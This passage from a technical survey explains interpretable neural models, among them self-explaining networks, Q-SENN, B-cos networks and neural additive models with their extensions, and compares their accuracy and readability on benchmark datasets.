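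The changes behind these gains make the prediction harder to interpret. A small network combines the weighted concepts instead of simply adding them, as the original did. Another small network then adds a prediction computed directly from the concepts, without the weights, and this makes up half of the final prediction on digits.

### Repairing the weights

Self-explaining networks have the fewest ways to fail when the inputs are few and already meaningful. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* describes a controller that connects phones to base stations, using 13 raw measurements as its concepts and no concept encoder. Its average return was 1.805, about the same as an ordinary deep network's 1.803, though stronger stability penalties lowered the return. The remaining risk in this setting is degenerate weights.

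Hammer and colleagues guard against this risk by checking nearby points, but real neighbours may be too far away in a table with many columns. They therefore create artificial ones at random positions between the point and another example with the same or a similar outcome. The penalty is the average squared difference between the network's output at these positions and the output predicted from the original point's weights.

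The penalty also helped when a more complex network generated the weights in a synthetic experiment. With it, the weights at the test point were 0.567 and 0.904, against true effects of 0.667 and 0.905, and the test error fell from 0.0444 to 0.0244. On a synthetic benchmark with step-shaped functions, the error in the size of the local effects was 0.13 with the penalty, 3.95 without it and 3.20 for LIME. Measures that check only the ranking of features showed no such advantage over post hoc methods.

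The case for input-dependent weights looks weaker on real data. On seven datasets from the public OpenML collection, the average AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.818 with the penalty and 0.808 without it. CatBoost, a black box built from decision trees, scored 0.829. Logistic regression, which uses the same weights for every case, scored 0.820, so varying the weights did not improve accuracy on average. On a dataset with 1,636 features, the penalty lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.752 because tuning on the validation data made it too strong.

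Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, block degenerate weights through the architecture. Their model is

f(x) = β₀ + Σ xⱼ βⱼ (1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), with gⱼ(0) = 0

where x₋ⱼ is the input without feature j, and a neural network computes the correction gⱼ. A feature therefore can't influence its own weight. The degenerate weight (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ is impossible because it depends on x₁. With features rescaled to an average of zero, the corrections vanish at the average input, and the slope for each feature there is exactly βⱼ. In a test with a known formula and 200 training examples, the model found the right coefficients and gave an irrelevant third feature a coefficient of zero.

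The restriction makes the model less flexible. When all the other features are at their averages, the output is a straight line in the remaining one, so the model can't represent a relationship as simple as y = x₁². When the others are not at their averages, a feature's weight is also no longer the full slope, because changing that feature alters the weights on the others.

For images, Lobet and Chiaromonte keep the user's chosen features (pixels, in their experiments) and constrain the part of the network that produces the weights. In their PiNets, an encoder condenses the image and a decoder expands the result into a map with one weight per pixel. The decoder has to build this map from spatial patterns, which makes it harder for the network to encode its prediction in meaningless weights. On synthetic shapes, the maps picked out the relevant pixels far better than those from the version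 with a crude final stage. Giving the network the correct maps for 25 training images, 3% of the total, improved its maps substantially. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary classifier.

They also trained a PiNet on satellite images of floods, using only the total flooded and dry area in each image as labels. Its weight maps scored 0.256 for overlap with hand-drawn maps of the water, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.332 for a similar network trained on the hand-drawn maps. The weights located much of the water without the network being trained on its location. Having to match an area constrains the weights more than having to match a class label, so it is unclear how well this would work for classifying everyday photographs.

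### Larger networks

The designs that keep both learned concepts and input-dependent weights have been tested on nothing larger than datasets such as DomainNet, which Sinha, Xiong and Zhang used with 126 object classes. Results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, come from a design that drops the input-dependent weights.

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) built that design, Q-SENN, on standard image networks. They train an ordinary network, select 50 of its features and compute a final layer in which each class uses about five of them. They set every weight in that layer to a positive constant, its negative or zero, so a feature counts for a class, counts against it or has no effect. They then retrain the features with this layer fixed, and repeat the cycle several times. Constant weights are perfectly stable, so Q-SENN doesn't need the compute-intensive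 stability penalty. The three permitted values also rule out nearly all the mixing that the original loss allows, because a mixture of features would generally need other weights.

Q-SENN reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the ordinary network, and 85.9% against 86.7% on photographs of 200 bird species. It did far better than the ordinary network, 67.3% against 39.4%, on a version of the bird data in which the background indicates the species during training but misleads at test time. Because it used so few features per class, Q-SENN was less able to rely on the background.

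It is less certain that people can understand the 50 features. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how closely each feature follows human-labelled bird attributes, and Q-SENN scored 2.2, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary network. Without the three-valued weights the score was 3.1, so simplifying the final layer made the features follow the attributes less closely. The researchers also used CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to suggest a name for each feature, but left tests with human subjects to future work. The design does not protect the features from the kind of attack that worked on PrototypeDL, which also had constant weights.

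B-cos networks do the opposite, keeping input-dependent weights but using no concepts. A network of ReLU units can also be written as a weighted sum for any given input. These units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, so each is either on or off for that input, and the remaining chain of weighted sums can be multiplied out into one. But *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the B-cos method to graph data, notes that the resulting weights do not in general show how well the input matches what the network has learned to detect.

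A B-cos unit changes this by computing

output = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is a weight vector of length 1 and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the input points in the same direction. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. For two inputs of length 1 with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3, the outputs are then 0.9 and 0.3. With B = 2 they are 0.81 and 0.09, so a poor match counts for much less. To produce a strong output, training has to turn the weights towards patterns that occur in the input. The units have no added constants, so multiplying out the layers gives f(x) = W(x)x exactly, and the contributions of the pixels add up to the class score.

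In *B-cos Networks* (2022), accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 93.8% and fell to 92.4% at the highest setting of B, while the explanations became significantly better at locating the relevant part of the image as B increased. The method also works with common large architectures. *B-cos LM* (2025) extends it to language by converting a pre-trained model during the fine-tuning it would need for its task anyway, which avoids training from scratch.

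Lobet and Chiaromonte object that a B-cos network never computes its prediction as a sum of pixel contributions. Someone has to multiply all the layers together to get that sum, whereas a self-explaining network computes it as its last step. The objection seems minor, because the sum is exact either way. It matters more that the terms of the sum refer to pixels. A pixel's contribution shows where the evidence is, but the viewer still has to guess whether a highlighted wing counted for its colour, its shape or its stripes.

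Individual tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads, are easier to understand, but their weights depend on the rest of the text. Suppose a model rates a film review containing the words "not good". The explanation might show "good" lowering the rating, because the model took "not" into account when computing the weight of "good". Readers have to work out for themselves that the negation caused this.

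## How does a neural additive model work?

A model that reads "not good" can lower its weight on "good" because of the word before it. A neural additive model rules out that kind of dependence, because each feature has its own curve and no other feature can change it. The design is a generalized additive model, or GAM, whose general form is

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a constant, and each fᵢ is the shape function of one feature. The link function g relates the expected outcome to the sum. For a house price, g changes nothing, so the sum is the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, and g(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The sum can take any value, and the inverse of g turns it into a probability. If every shape function is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

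### From splines to trees to networks

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs and described them in a 1990 book. Early GAMs used splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. The curves were fitted by *backfitting*, which holds every curve but one fixed, subtracts their contributions from the outcome, and fits the remaining curve to what is left. It repeats this for each feature in turn, cycling through them until the curves barely change.

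Splines can smooth away real detail, so the explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from boosted decision trees, small trees that each correct a little of the error left by the trees before them. Each tree uses a single feature, and training cycles through the features. The trees for one feature add up to a step function, which can jump at any point. According to Agarwal and colleagues, an accurate EBM needs millions of trees.

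Neural versions of additive models go back to 1999, but those networks usually had only one to five hidden units per feature, and a person had to inspect plots to decide when to add more. The neural additive model (NAM), which Agarwal and colleagues first described in 2020, uses much larger networks and trains them automatically.

### The architecture

For each feature's network, Agarwal and colleagues used either three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ordinary units or one layer of 1,024 special units. Gradient descent trains all the networks at the same time, rather than one at a time as in backfitting. Because the output is a sum, every network gets the same error signal for a given training example, and the networks differ only in which feature they can use to reduce the error.

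Each curve is centred on zero, so a positive value raises the prediction above the baseline and a negative value lowers it. Centring also allows a curve to be deleted without shifting the average score. In a NAM trained on the COMPAS data, the curve for race assigned Black defendants a higher risk than white or Asian defendants. Agarwal and colleagues suggest setting that curve to zero after training, although this reduces accuracy somewhat. They advise against removing race before training, because correlated features would then probably pick up its effect, making it harder to find.

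After training, each network is in effect a lookup table. A hospital could throw the networks away and compute every prediction from the plots.

### One prediction by hand

Suppose a NAM predicts death in intensive care from three features, with a constant of −2.0. These numbers are invented. For one patient, the curves give:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 |
| Age 84 | +0.9 |
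| Moderate coma | +0.6 |
| Normal heart rate | −0.2 |
| Sum | −0.7 |

The probability is 1/(1 + e^0.7), or about 33%. With the constant alone it would be 1/(1 + e^2), about 12%.

The contributions add up as log-odds, not as probabilities, so a feature's effect in percentage points depends on the patient's other features. Age adds 0.9 for every 84-year-old, which multiplies the odds of death by about 2.5. That raises the probability from 17% to 33% for this patient, but only from 88% to 95% for a patient whose other terms add up to +2.

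### Why ordinary networks miss sharp jumps

Real data contain jumps that a model should not smooth over. On MIMIC-II, a set of intensive-care records, the NAM's curve for one measure of lung function showed risk dropping suddenly at a value of 332. Most patients had not been tested, and their missing values had been replaced with the average, 332. Doctors often skip the test when a patient's lungs seem healthy, so this value was associated with lower risk. The jump accurately reflected the data and revealed a problem with how missing values had been handled.

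Agarwal and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks can learn sharp jumps by trying to overfit them to a deliberately jagged dataset. They took 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, picked a random probability for each, and used it to draw 100 yes-or-no labels for that point. A network with 1,024 ReLU units and a deeper network both failed, learning fairly smooth curves even after 10,000 passes through the data.

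The points are about 0.02 apart, so a ReLU unit that must rise by 1 between two neighbours needs a slope of about 50. Ordinary networks start with much smaller weights and adjust them in small steps. The unit also keeps rising after the jump, so other units have to cancel it out. The problem disappeared when each training step used all the data instead of the usual small batch, so the network could represent the jagged curve but was hard to fit to it with small batches.

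Their remedy is the exp-centred unit, or ExU:

h(x) = f(e^w (x − b))

The parameter b sets where the unit switches on, and e^w sets how steeply it rises. A weight of 4 gives a slope of about 55 and a weight of 5 gives about 148, so small changes in w change the steepness a lot. Agarwal and colleagues use a ReLU capped at 1 as f in their NAMs. With w = 4, the unit's output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.018 and then stays flat, which is nearly a step. They also start the weights at around 3 to 4 so that the curve is jagged before training begins. Networks of these units fitted the jagged dataset much better.

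A network that can jump between any two neighbouring points can also fit noise, so it needs strong regularization. Agarwal and colleagues use four kinds:

- dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training;
- weight decay, which penalises large weights;
- an output penalty, which keeps a contribution near zero unless the data support it;
- feature dropout, which switches off whole feature networks, so that correlated features share the credit.

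They also average an ensemble of 20 networks, each trained on a different split of the data. Averaging mostly removes accidental jumps in any one network's curve, and plotting all the curves together shows where the networks disagree. *NODE-GAM* (2021) reports scores with and without averaging. On MIMIC-II, averaging raised the score of NAMs with ExUs from 82.4 to 83.0, and that of NAMs with ordinary units from 82.7 to 82.9. ExUs did slightly worse than ordinary units there until averaging removed some of their noise. On a credit-card fraud dataset, the gains were 0.5 points with ExUs and 0.1 points with ordinary units.

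ExUs seem less essential than the jagged dataset suggests. Agarwal and colleagues used ExUs for only two of the five real datasets in the original experiments. They made no real difference to accuracy on MIMIC-II, and they raised the score on credit-card fraud from about 0.974 to 0.980. The NAM for California house prices used ordinary ReLU units and still learned sharp jumps at the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles, so ordinary units can apparently learn a few large jumps if there is plenty of data around them.

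### The original results and the housing gap

The original comparison covered two classification tasks, where higher scores are better and 1 is perfect, and two regression tasks, where lower errors are better.

| Model | MIMIC-II (score) | Credit-card fraud (score) | California Housing (error) | FICO credit score (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
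| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, unrestricted) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The NAM and the EBM perform similarly on all four datasets, so it made little difference whether networks or trees were used to fit the curves. Replacing straight lines with curves helped a great deal on three of the datasets. The largest remaining gap to the unrestricted network is on California Housing.

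Geography probably explains much of that gap. In an additive model, the predicted price difference between two latitudes must be the same at every longitude. Redding lies almost due north of San Francisco and has much cheaper houses, but the longitude curve gives both the same premium. The latitude curve can lower the prediction for Redding only by lowering it everywhere else at that latitude. However flexible the two curves are, they can't raise the prediction for one expensive area without also raising it for other places at the same latitude or longitude.

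Koike's comparison of EBMs with and without terms for pairs of features supports this explanation. On California Housing, the pairwise terms cut the error from 0.550 to 0.462, which was enough to beat an unrestricted network (0.512) and roughly match XGBoost (0.469). On hourly bicycle rentals, they halved the error, from 99.8 to 49.4. On two classification datasets, about income and diabetes, they raised the score by only 0.001 and 0.002. How much accuracy a purely additive model loses thus depends on how strongly the features in the dataset interact.

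### Several tasks at once, and readable weights

Agarwal and colleagues argue for networks over trees mainly because networks are more flexible. For instance, a NAM can learn several related tasks together. Each feature has several networks, and the model learns a separate weighted sum of their outputs for each task. This sum is a single curve, so the reader still sees one plot for each feature in each task.

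In a test on six synthetic tasks that shared the curves for two features and differed in the third, the multitask NAM had an average squared error of 0.712 over 20 runs, compared with 1.083 for separate NAMs. Random noise in the data alone accounts for about 0.69, so the multitask NAM was close to the best possible. Giving the separate models extra networks did not close the gap, because those models still could not pool examples across tasks.

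The gain on real data was small. With men and women as separate tasks on COMPAS, the score rose from 0.737 to 0.739, well within the variation between test splits. But the multitask curves showed differences between men and women that the single model had averaged away. Charge severity mattered almost twice as much for women as for men, and the pattern for race also differed. The single model's curves mostly described men because men make up 81% of the data.

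In another experiment, a NAM produced the parameters of a second model, which predicted the risk of death for Covid-19 patients under different treatments. This resembles a self-explaining network with a readable coefficient function, because each patient gets individual weights and curves show how each input affects those weights. The first model must be trainable by gradient descent as part of a larger one, which rules out boosted trees. Agarwal and colleagues trained the combined model on data from more than 3,000 patients. The estimated benefit of anticoagulants and of anti-inflammatory painkillers fell as a blood marker of inflammation rose, while that of glucocorticoids (steroids) rose slightly.

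Calling these estimates benefits is risky. Agarwal and colleagues warn that NAMs are not causal models and that the curves do not predict the effect of an intervention. Unless doctors assigned the drugs at random, a drug could look less useful in patients with severe inflammation because the sickest of them received it.

### Additive models against today's best

Until recently, comparisons tended to find additive models nearly as accurate as black-box models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of GAM with five black-box models on 20 datasets and found the GAMs competitive. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), Doohan, Kook and Burke reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data. They judged the loss of accuracy modest for many applications and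 found that GAMs compared most favorably on smaller datasets. Billa and colleagues found that, among interpretable methods, EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) performed best on regression tasks, but no method was consistently best on classification.

Black-box models have since improved, and the strongest are now tabular foundation models, networks trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly synthetic tables. They use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of the rest, without further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuously updated benchmark of 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. The benchmark ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of doing better on a dataset. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000.

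*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. The table shows some of its ratings for the best version of each model. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was, on average.

| Model | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
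| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

The EBM came 58th of 99 entries, many of which are versions of the same model. By these ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98% of datasets and LightGBM on about 71%. But Elo counts wins regardless of their size, and in the last column, the EBM is much closer to boosted trees than to a linear model. The leaderboard has no neural additive model. Its EBM can include pairwise terms, so a purely additive model would probably rank lower.

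An additive model did better on another benchmark, TALENT, which has 300 datasets. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a spline model with pairwise terms on these datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models on regression and 7th of 32 on classification, without tuning for individual datasets.

Dimitriadis and colleagues then removed a connected region from the middle of the training data and tested the model on that region. Across 22 regression datasets, the spline model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18. Much of the average advantage comes from two datasets on which LightGBM failed badly, but the typical difference was still sizeable, at about 0.12 in R², the share of the variation that a model explains. They attribute the result to the smoothness of splines, which continue a trend across a gap. The result may not extend to EBMs, whose curves are step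 functions, or to NAMs with very jagged curves.

To use a NAM on text, someone first has to turn the text into meaningful features. Condor and Pardos (2024), in *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models*, did this for 1,313 pupils' answers to a question about sound waves. They took 62 phrases and words from the marking scheme, such as "water is more dense", and measured how close each answer was to each one. The NAM's grades agreed with human grades significantly better than logistic regression's did, and slightly but not significantly less well than those of DeBERTa, a language model that takes the raw text as input. A teacher can see how much each idea added to a grade, but another neural network calculates how close an answer is to that idea, and the NAM's curves do not explain that calculation.

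## How far have neural additive models been extended, and can people still read them?

To price Redding correctly without underpricing everywhere else at its latitude, a model of California house prices has to use latitude and longitude together. A neural additive model can't do this, so the most common extension adds functions of two features:

g(E[y]) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢⱼ is a surface, which people usually draw as a heat map with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. A single latitude–longitude map can show a premium for San Francisco and none for Redding.

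### The cost of pairs

A dataset with D features has D(D−1)/2 possible pairs, which is 28 for the eight features of California Housing, 4,950 for 100 features and about 12.5 million for 5,000. Pairs also make the model slower to read. To find out what longitude contributed to one prediction, someone has to look up a value on the longitude curve and on each heat map that includes longitude, of which there could be up to seven.

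Most designs therefore keep only some feature pairs. NODE-GAM, which builds its curves from decision trees that gradient descent can train, chooses pairs during that training. GAMI-Net trains the single-feature curves first, then ranks pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. It considers a pair only if it has kept the curve for at least one of the two features.

In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022), Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan measured how much a NAM improves when it includes a function for every pair of features. On California Housing, the pairs cut error from 0.572 to 0.492, slightly better than an unrestricted network (0.501). On a credit-scoring dataset from FICO, they made no difference. On CoverType, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land, pairs raised accuracy from 73.6% to 88.7%, but an unrestricted network reached 96.9%.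 With triples added, the researchers' own model reached 96.3%, but they argue that a function of three features is too hard to draw to count as interpretable.

### Building every curve from shared parts

A NAM with 100 features contains 100 separate networks. Radenovic and colleagues replace them with one network that takes a single number and returns 100 values, h₁(x) to h₁₀₀(x), called basis functions. Each feature's curve is a weighted sum of these:

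fᵢ(x) = aᵢ₁h₁(x) + aᵢ₂h₂(x) + … + aᵢ,₁₀₀h₁₀₀(x)

For example, one basis function might rise steadily and another might jump halfway along. A feature with a gradual effect would have its weight on the first, and a feature with a threshold would have it on the second. Each feature still has a single curve that can be plotted as before, so readers don't need to study the basis functions.

The saving grows with the number of features. A typical NAM uses 6,402 parameters per feature, or 640,200 for 100 features. The neural basis model uses 62,820 for the shared network plus 101 per feature, or 72,920 for 100 features. With ten features, the two models are about the same size.

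Neural basis models save the most computation over NAMs on text. In the Newsgroups dataset, each post has 146,016 word features, nearly all of them zero. A neural basis model can compute its basis functions at zero once and reuse the result. It processed about 9,000 posts a second, compared with 23 for a NAM, which had 984 million parameters.

### Polynomials

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, go back to something simpler than curves. Their model, SPAM, is a polynomial, with one weight for each feature and one for each product of two features. Newsgroups has over ten billion such products, so SPAM does not store their weights separately. It learns a short list of squared sums, such as

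3(x₁ + 2x₂)² = 3x₁² + 12x₁x₂ + 12x₂²

Three learned numbers (3, 1 and 2) determine all the weights on the right. With 100 features, ten such squares need 1,010 numbers, compared with 4,950 for a full list of pair weights. Readers can still recover the weight of any pair by expanding the squares. However, the pair weights can no longer vary independently. In practice, SPAM takes the square root of each product to keep pairs on the same scale as single features, so features of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.55 instead of 0.30.

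Both models ran on the same large datasets. Scores are accuracy, except for household objects, where the score is average precision. Higher is better.

| Dataset | Features | Linear | Basis model | Basis model with pairs | SPAM with pairs | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 278 | 0.745 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.768 |
| Birds, 1,486 species | 278 | 0.393 | 0.423 | 0.468 | 0.461 | 0.458 |
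| Household objects | 2,618 | 0.192 | 0.217 | 0.238 | 0.236 | 0.238 |
| Newsgroups | 146,016 | 0.824 | 0.845 | not run | 0.847 | 0.849 |

An ordinary image network first scored each bird photograph for 278 attributes, such as orange legs, striped wings or a needle-shaped beak, and these scores were the input features. The household objects had similar lists of parts and attributes. The unrestricted network in the last column received the same attributes, so the table shows that pairs capture about as much as a deep network can extract from them. The step from pixels to attributes remains opaque.

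SPAM did well here with plain products and no curves, probably because an attribute such as orange legs is either present or absent, so a curve adds little. Curves helped more with house prices, where plain products gave an error of 0.647 and replacing each feature with a learned curve before multiplying reduced it to 0.491.

The bird models are hard to read as a whole because 278 attributes make 38,503 pairs. Dubey and colleagues found that 6% of the pairs were enough for competitive accuracy on the 200 species, but that is still about 2,300 pairs. A person can realistically read only the largest terms for one photograph.

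### Smaller models

*Structural Neural Additive Models* (Luber, Thielmann and Säfken, 2023) shrinks the model without sharing a network. It returns to splines, which are curves made of joined polynomial pieces, but learns where the pieces join during training, so that a curve can bend sharply where needed to fit the data. The whole model has a few hundred parameters, few enough to calculate confidence bands around each curve.

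In *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024) build each curve from 100 fixed cosine waves and train only their weights. On the FICO data, their model has 3,901 parameters, compared with about 262,000 for a NAM, and scores slightly higher (0.804 against 0.799). Training has a single best solution, so the curves do not depend on a random starting point. Across 14 datasets, no additive model was consistently best, which suggests that most of a NAM's parameters do little for accuracy. They may even make the model harder to interpret. On a lending dataset, the NAM's curves were so much rougher than the other models' that Zhang and colleagues question how interpretable they are.

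### Choosing features during training

Shared basis functions save memory, but the model still has to evaluate every pair of features. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) found that all-pairs versions of the NAM and the neural basis model could not handle more than 100 features, even on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

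In some extensions of neural additive models (NAMs), the number of curves and heat maps is fixed in advance, and the features that go into them are learned during training. Each sub-network has a selector, a list of weights over all the features that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the features as its input. Early in training, a selector over three features might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The weights gradually sharpen to, say, (1, 0, 0), which leaves the sub-network with a single feature that a person can put on an axis. A heat map has two selectors, one for each axis. With 500 features, a NAM with every pair needs about 850 million parameters, while one limited to 500 curves and 500 pairs needs 7.5 million.

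They tested six classification datasets with 561 to 5,000 features. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, a NAM with a curve for each of the 784 pixels scored 86.3%. A model with only 50 curves and 50 heat maps for pairs of features matched it, and one with 500 of each reached 89.5%, compared with 91.0% for an unrestricted network. But logistic regression beat every other model on two of the six datasets, so having many features is not in itself a reason to model pairs.

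Pixels are also poor features to plot, because a reader learns almost nothing from the curve for one pixel of a shirt. The study does show that additive models can now run on data of this size.

### When a curve becomes a band

The number of heat maps grows quickly, and *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) tries to avoid them. The model gives each feature several small networks, called experts, which receive only that feature. A gate that uses all the features sets each expert's weight. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs, and the prediction is the sum of the contributions.

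In one of their synthetic datasets, the outcome is x₁ − 0.5 plus a wave when x₂ is 1, and x₁ − 0.5 minus the same wave when x₂ is −1. At x₁ = 0.125, where the wave peaks at 1, the outcome is about 0.625 in the first case and −1.375 in the second. A NAM has only one curve for x₁, so the waves cancel and it learns nearly a straight line, which gives −0.375 there. With experts, the gate can use x₂ to select the right wave.

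The plot for x₁ is now a band whose edges are the highest and lowest expert outputs at each value of x₁. The contribution of x₁ is a weighted average of those outputs, so it stays within the band for every possible input. A penalty on the spread between experts controls the band's width. On California Housing, Xiong and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and measured how much of the variation in each feature's contribution came from that feature's own value, averaged over the eight features.

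| Penalty strength | Share due to the feature's own value | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.451 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.458 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.515 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.582 |

With the strongest penalty, the experts' outputs agree, and the model becomes an ordinary additive one with a similar error. At the recommended setting of 0.1, its error is close to that of XGBoost's unrestricted boosted trees (0.443).

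Xiong and colleagues consider this more interpretable because a reader needs one plot per feature and no heat maps. But the plots carry less information than a NAM's. A NAM's curve gives the exact contribution for every house at a given longitude, while a band gives only the limits. Between longitudes −120 and −119, the band for house prices is wide, with most houses near its lower edge and those on the coast higher. The reader has to run the gate to find out where one house falls. At the recommended setting, the gate and the other features account for nearly half of the variation.

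The label on a contribution can also mislead. Suppose one of the two experts for floor area always outputs +10, the other always outputs −10, and the gate selects between them based on the distance to the station. The contribution listed under floor area then depends only on distance. The degenerate weights of a self-explaining network cause the same problem, but here it is visible as a wide flat band, and the penalty discourages it.

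### What people can follow

Few studies have tested how well people can read these models. The most direct evidence on curves comes from Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*. They fitted three types of additive model to 20 real datasets, chose 144 of the resulting plots and removed the labels. Fifty-seven people who had passed a test of reading line graphs rated the mental effort each plot required, from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high).

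The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs. A simple formula explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

A curve with no kinks has a predicted effort of 1.7, one with four kinks 3.9 and one with 50 kinks 7.1. Because of the logarithm, the first kink adds almost a full point and the fiftieth adds 0.03. Smoothing a curve from four kinks to one would therefore help much more than smoothing it from 50 to 40. In a preliminary analysis, more participants misread values on plots with higher predicted effort, so the ratings seem to reflect real difficulty. The study measured the effort of reading single plots without any subject matter. It did not test how many curves a person can combine, or whether a doctor would find a jagged curve easier to read if the jumps made medical sense.

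Dubey and colleagues tested something closer to using a whole model, with 150 online participants per experiment. Each participant studied eight bird photographs, four of each of two species, along with the model's explanations. Each explanation listed the seven largest contributions. Participants then saw only the explanations for new photographs and guessed which species the model had predicted.

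Participants guessed correctly 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with a linear model and 65% with LIME explanations of a deep network. Random guessing would give 50%. About three of SPAM's seven terms were pairs, so pairs did not stop people from using the explanations. For both SPAM and LIME, accuracy peaked at seven terms and fell with longer lists. Participants saw lists of numbers, not curves, and SPAM's lead over the linear model was barely statistically significant (p = 0.038). Still, if people do best with about seven terms, they can read a model with 1,000 plots only one prediction at a time, and someone has to decide which terms to show.

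### Which features settle a prediction?

One way to shorten an explanation is to look for a *sufficient reason*, a set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. The invented intensive-care model gave one patient log-odds of −0.7, which means it predicted survival. Suppose each contribution could rise as follows if that feature changed:

| Feature | Contribution now | Highest possible | Possible rise |
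|---|---|---|---|
| Age 84 | +0.9 | +1.1 | 0.2 |
| Moderate coma | +0.6 | +2.0 | 1.4 |
| Normal heart rate | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.8 |

The prediction flips if the total rises by 0.7 or more. Fixing the coma score alone is not enough, because the other two could add 1.0. Fixing both the coma score and heart rate guarantees the prediction, because the total could then rise by only 0.2. Age has the largest contribution but does not need to be fixed, because at 84 it is already close to its worst value.

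The method works for any additive classifier. It ranks the features by how far each could push the sum towards the other answer, then fixes them one by one, starting with the largest, until the rest can't change the classifier's answer. The only difficult step is finding the highest or lowest point of each feature's curve.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that that step can be very hard. If each feature has a short list of possible values, a program can try them all. If the curves are splines, a formula gives their extremes. But if the curves are neural networks or boosted trees and the features can take any value, no method is fast in every case unless P = NP. They also show that exact SHAP values are intractable for additive classifiers of every type, even with short lists of values. For additive regression on such lists, SHAP values are easy to compute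 because each feature's share is its contribution minus the average contribution. This formula doesn't work for classifiers because they apply a yes-or-no cut-off to the sum. The proofs do not cover models that include pairs of features.

These are worst-case results, and grouping a feature's values into bins, as EBMs commonly do, avoids many of them. For NAMs with continuous features, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a smallest sufficient set. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays within a given limit for every input in a given range. The verifier first narrows down the extreme of each feature's curve, working on all the features in parallel, until the algorithm can rank the features. A binary search then finds how many of the top features the algorithm must fix. For 24 features,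 this search takes about five checks, while trying every subset could take nearly 17 million. The guarantee covers changes up to a set distance from the original input.

They compared the algorithm with an older method that tries dropping each feature in turn and keeps the necessary ones. The older method's result depends on the order in which it tries the features.

| Dataset | New algorithm | Older method, fixed order | Older method, ordered by sensitivity |
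|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The average explanation is within the seven terms that people handled best. However, the algorithm was slower than both alternatives on FICO HELOC, and two to five minutes per prediction is too long for many uses.

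Checking each curve at 1,000 evenly spaced points takes only five to seven seconds. But when the researchers used the verifier to check explanations found this way, only 31% on the credit data and 25% on FICO HELOC were sufficient. A narrow peak can fall between two sampled points. People usually draw shape plots from sampled points too, so a plot can miss the same peak.

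## Can the curves learned by an additive model be trusted?

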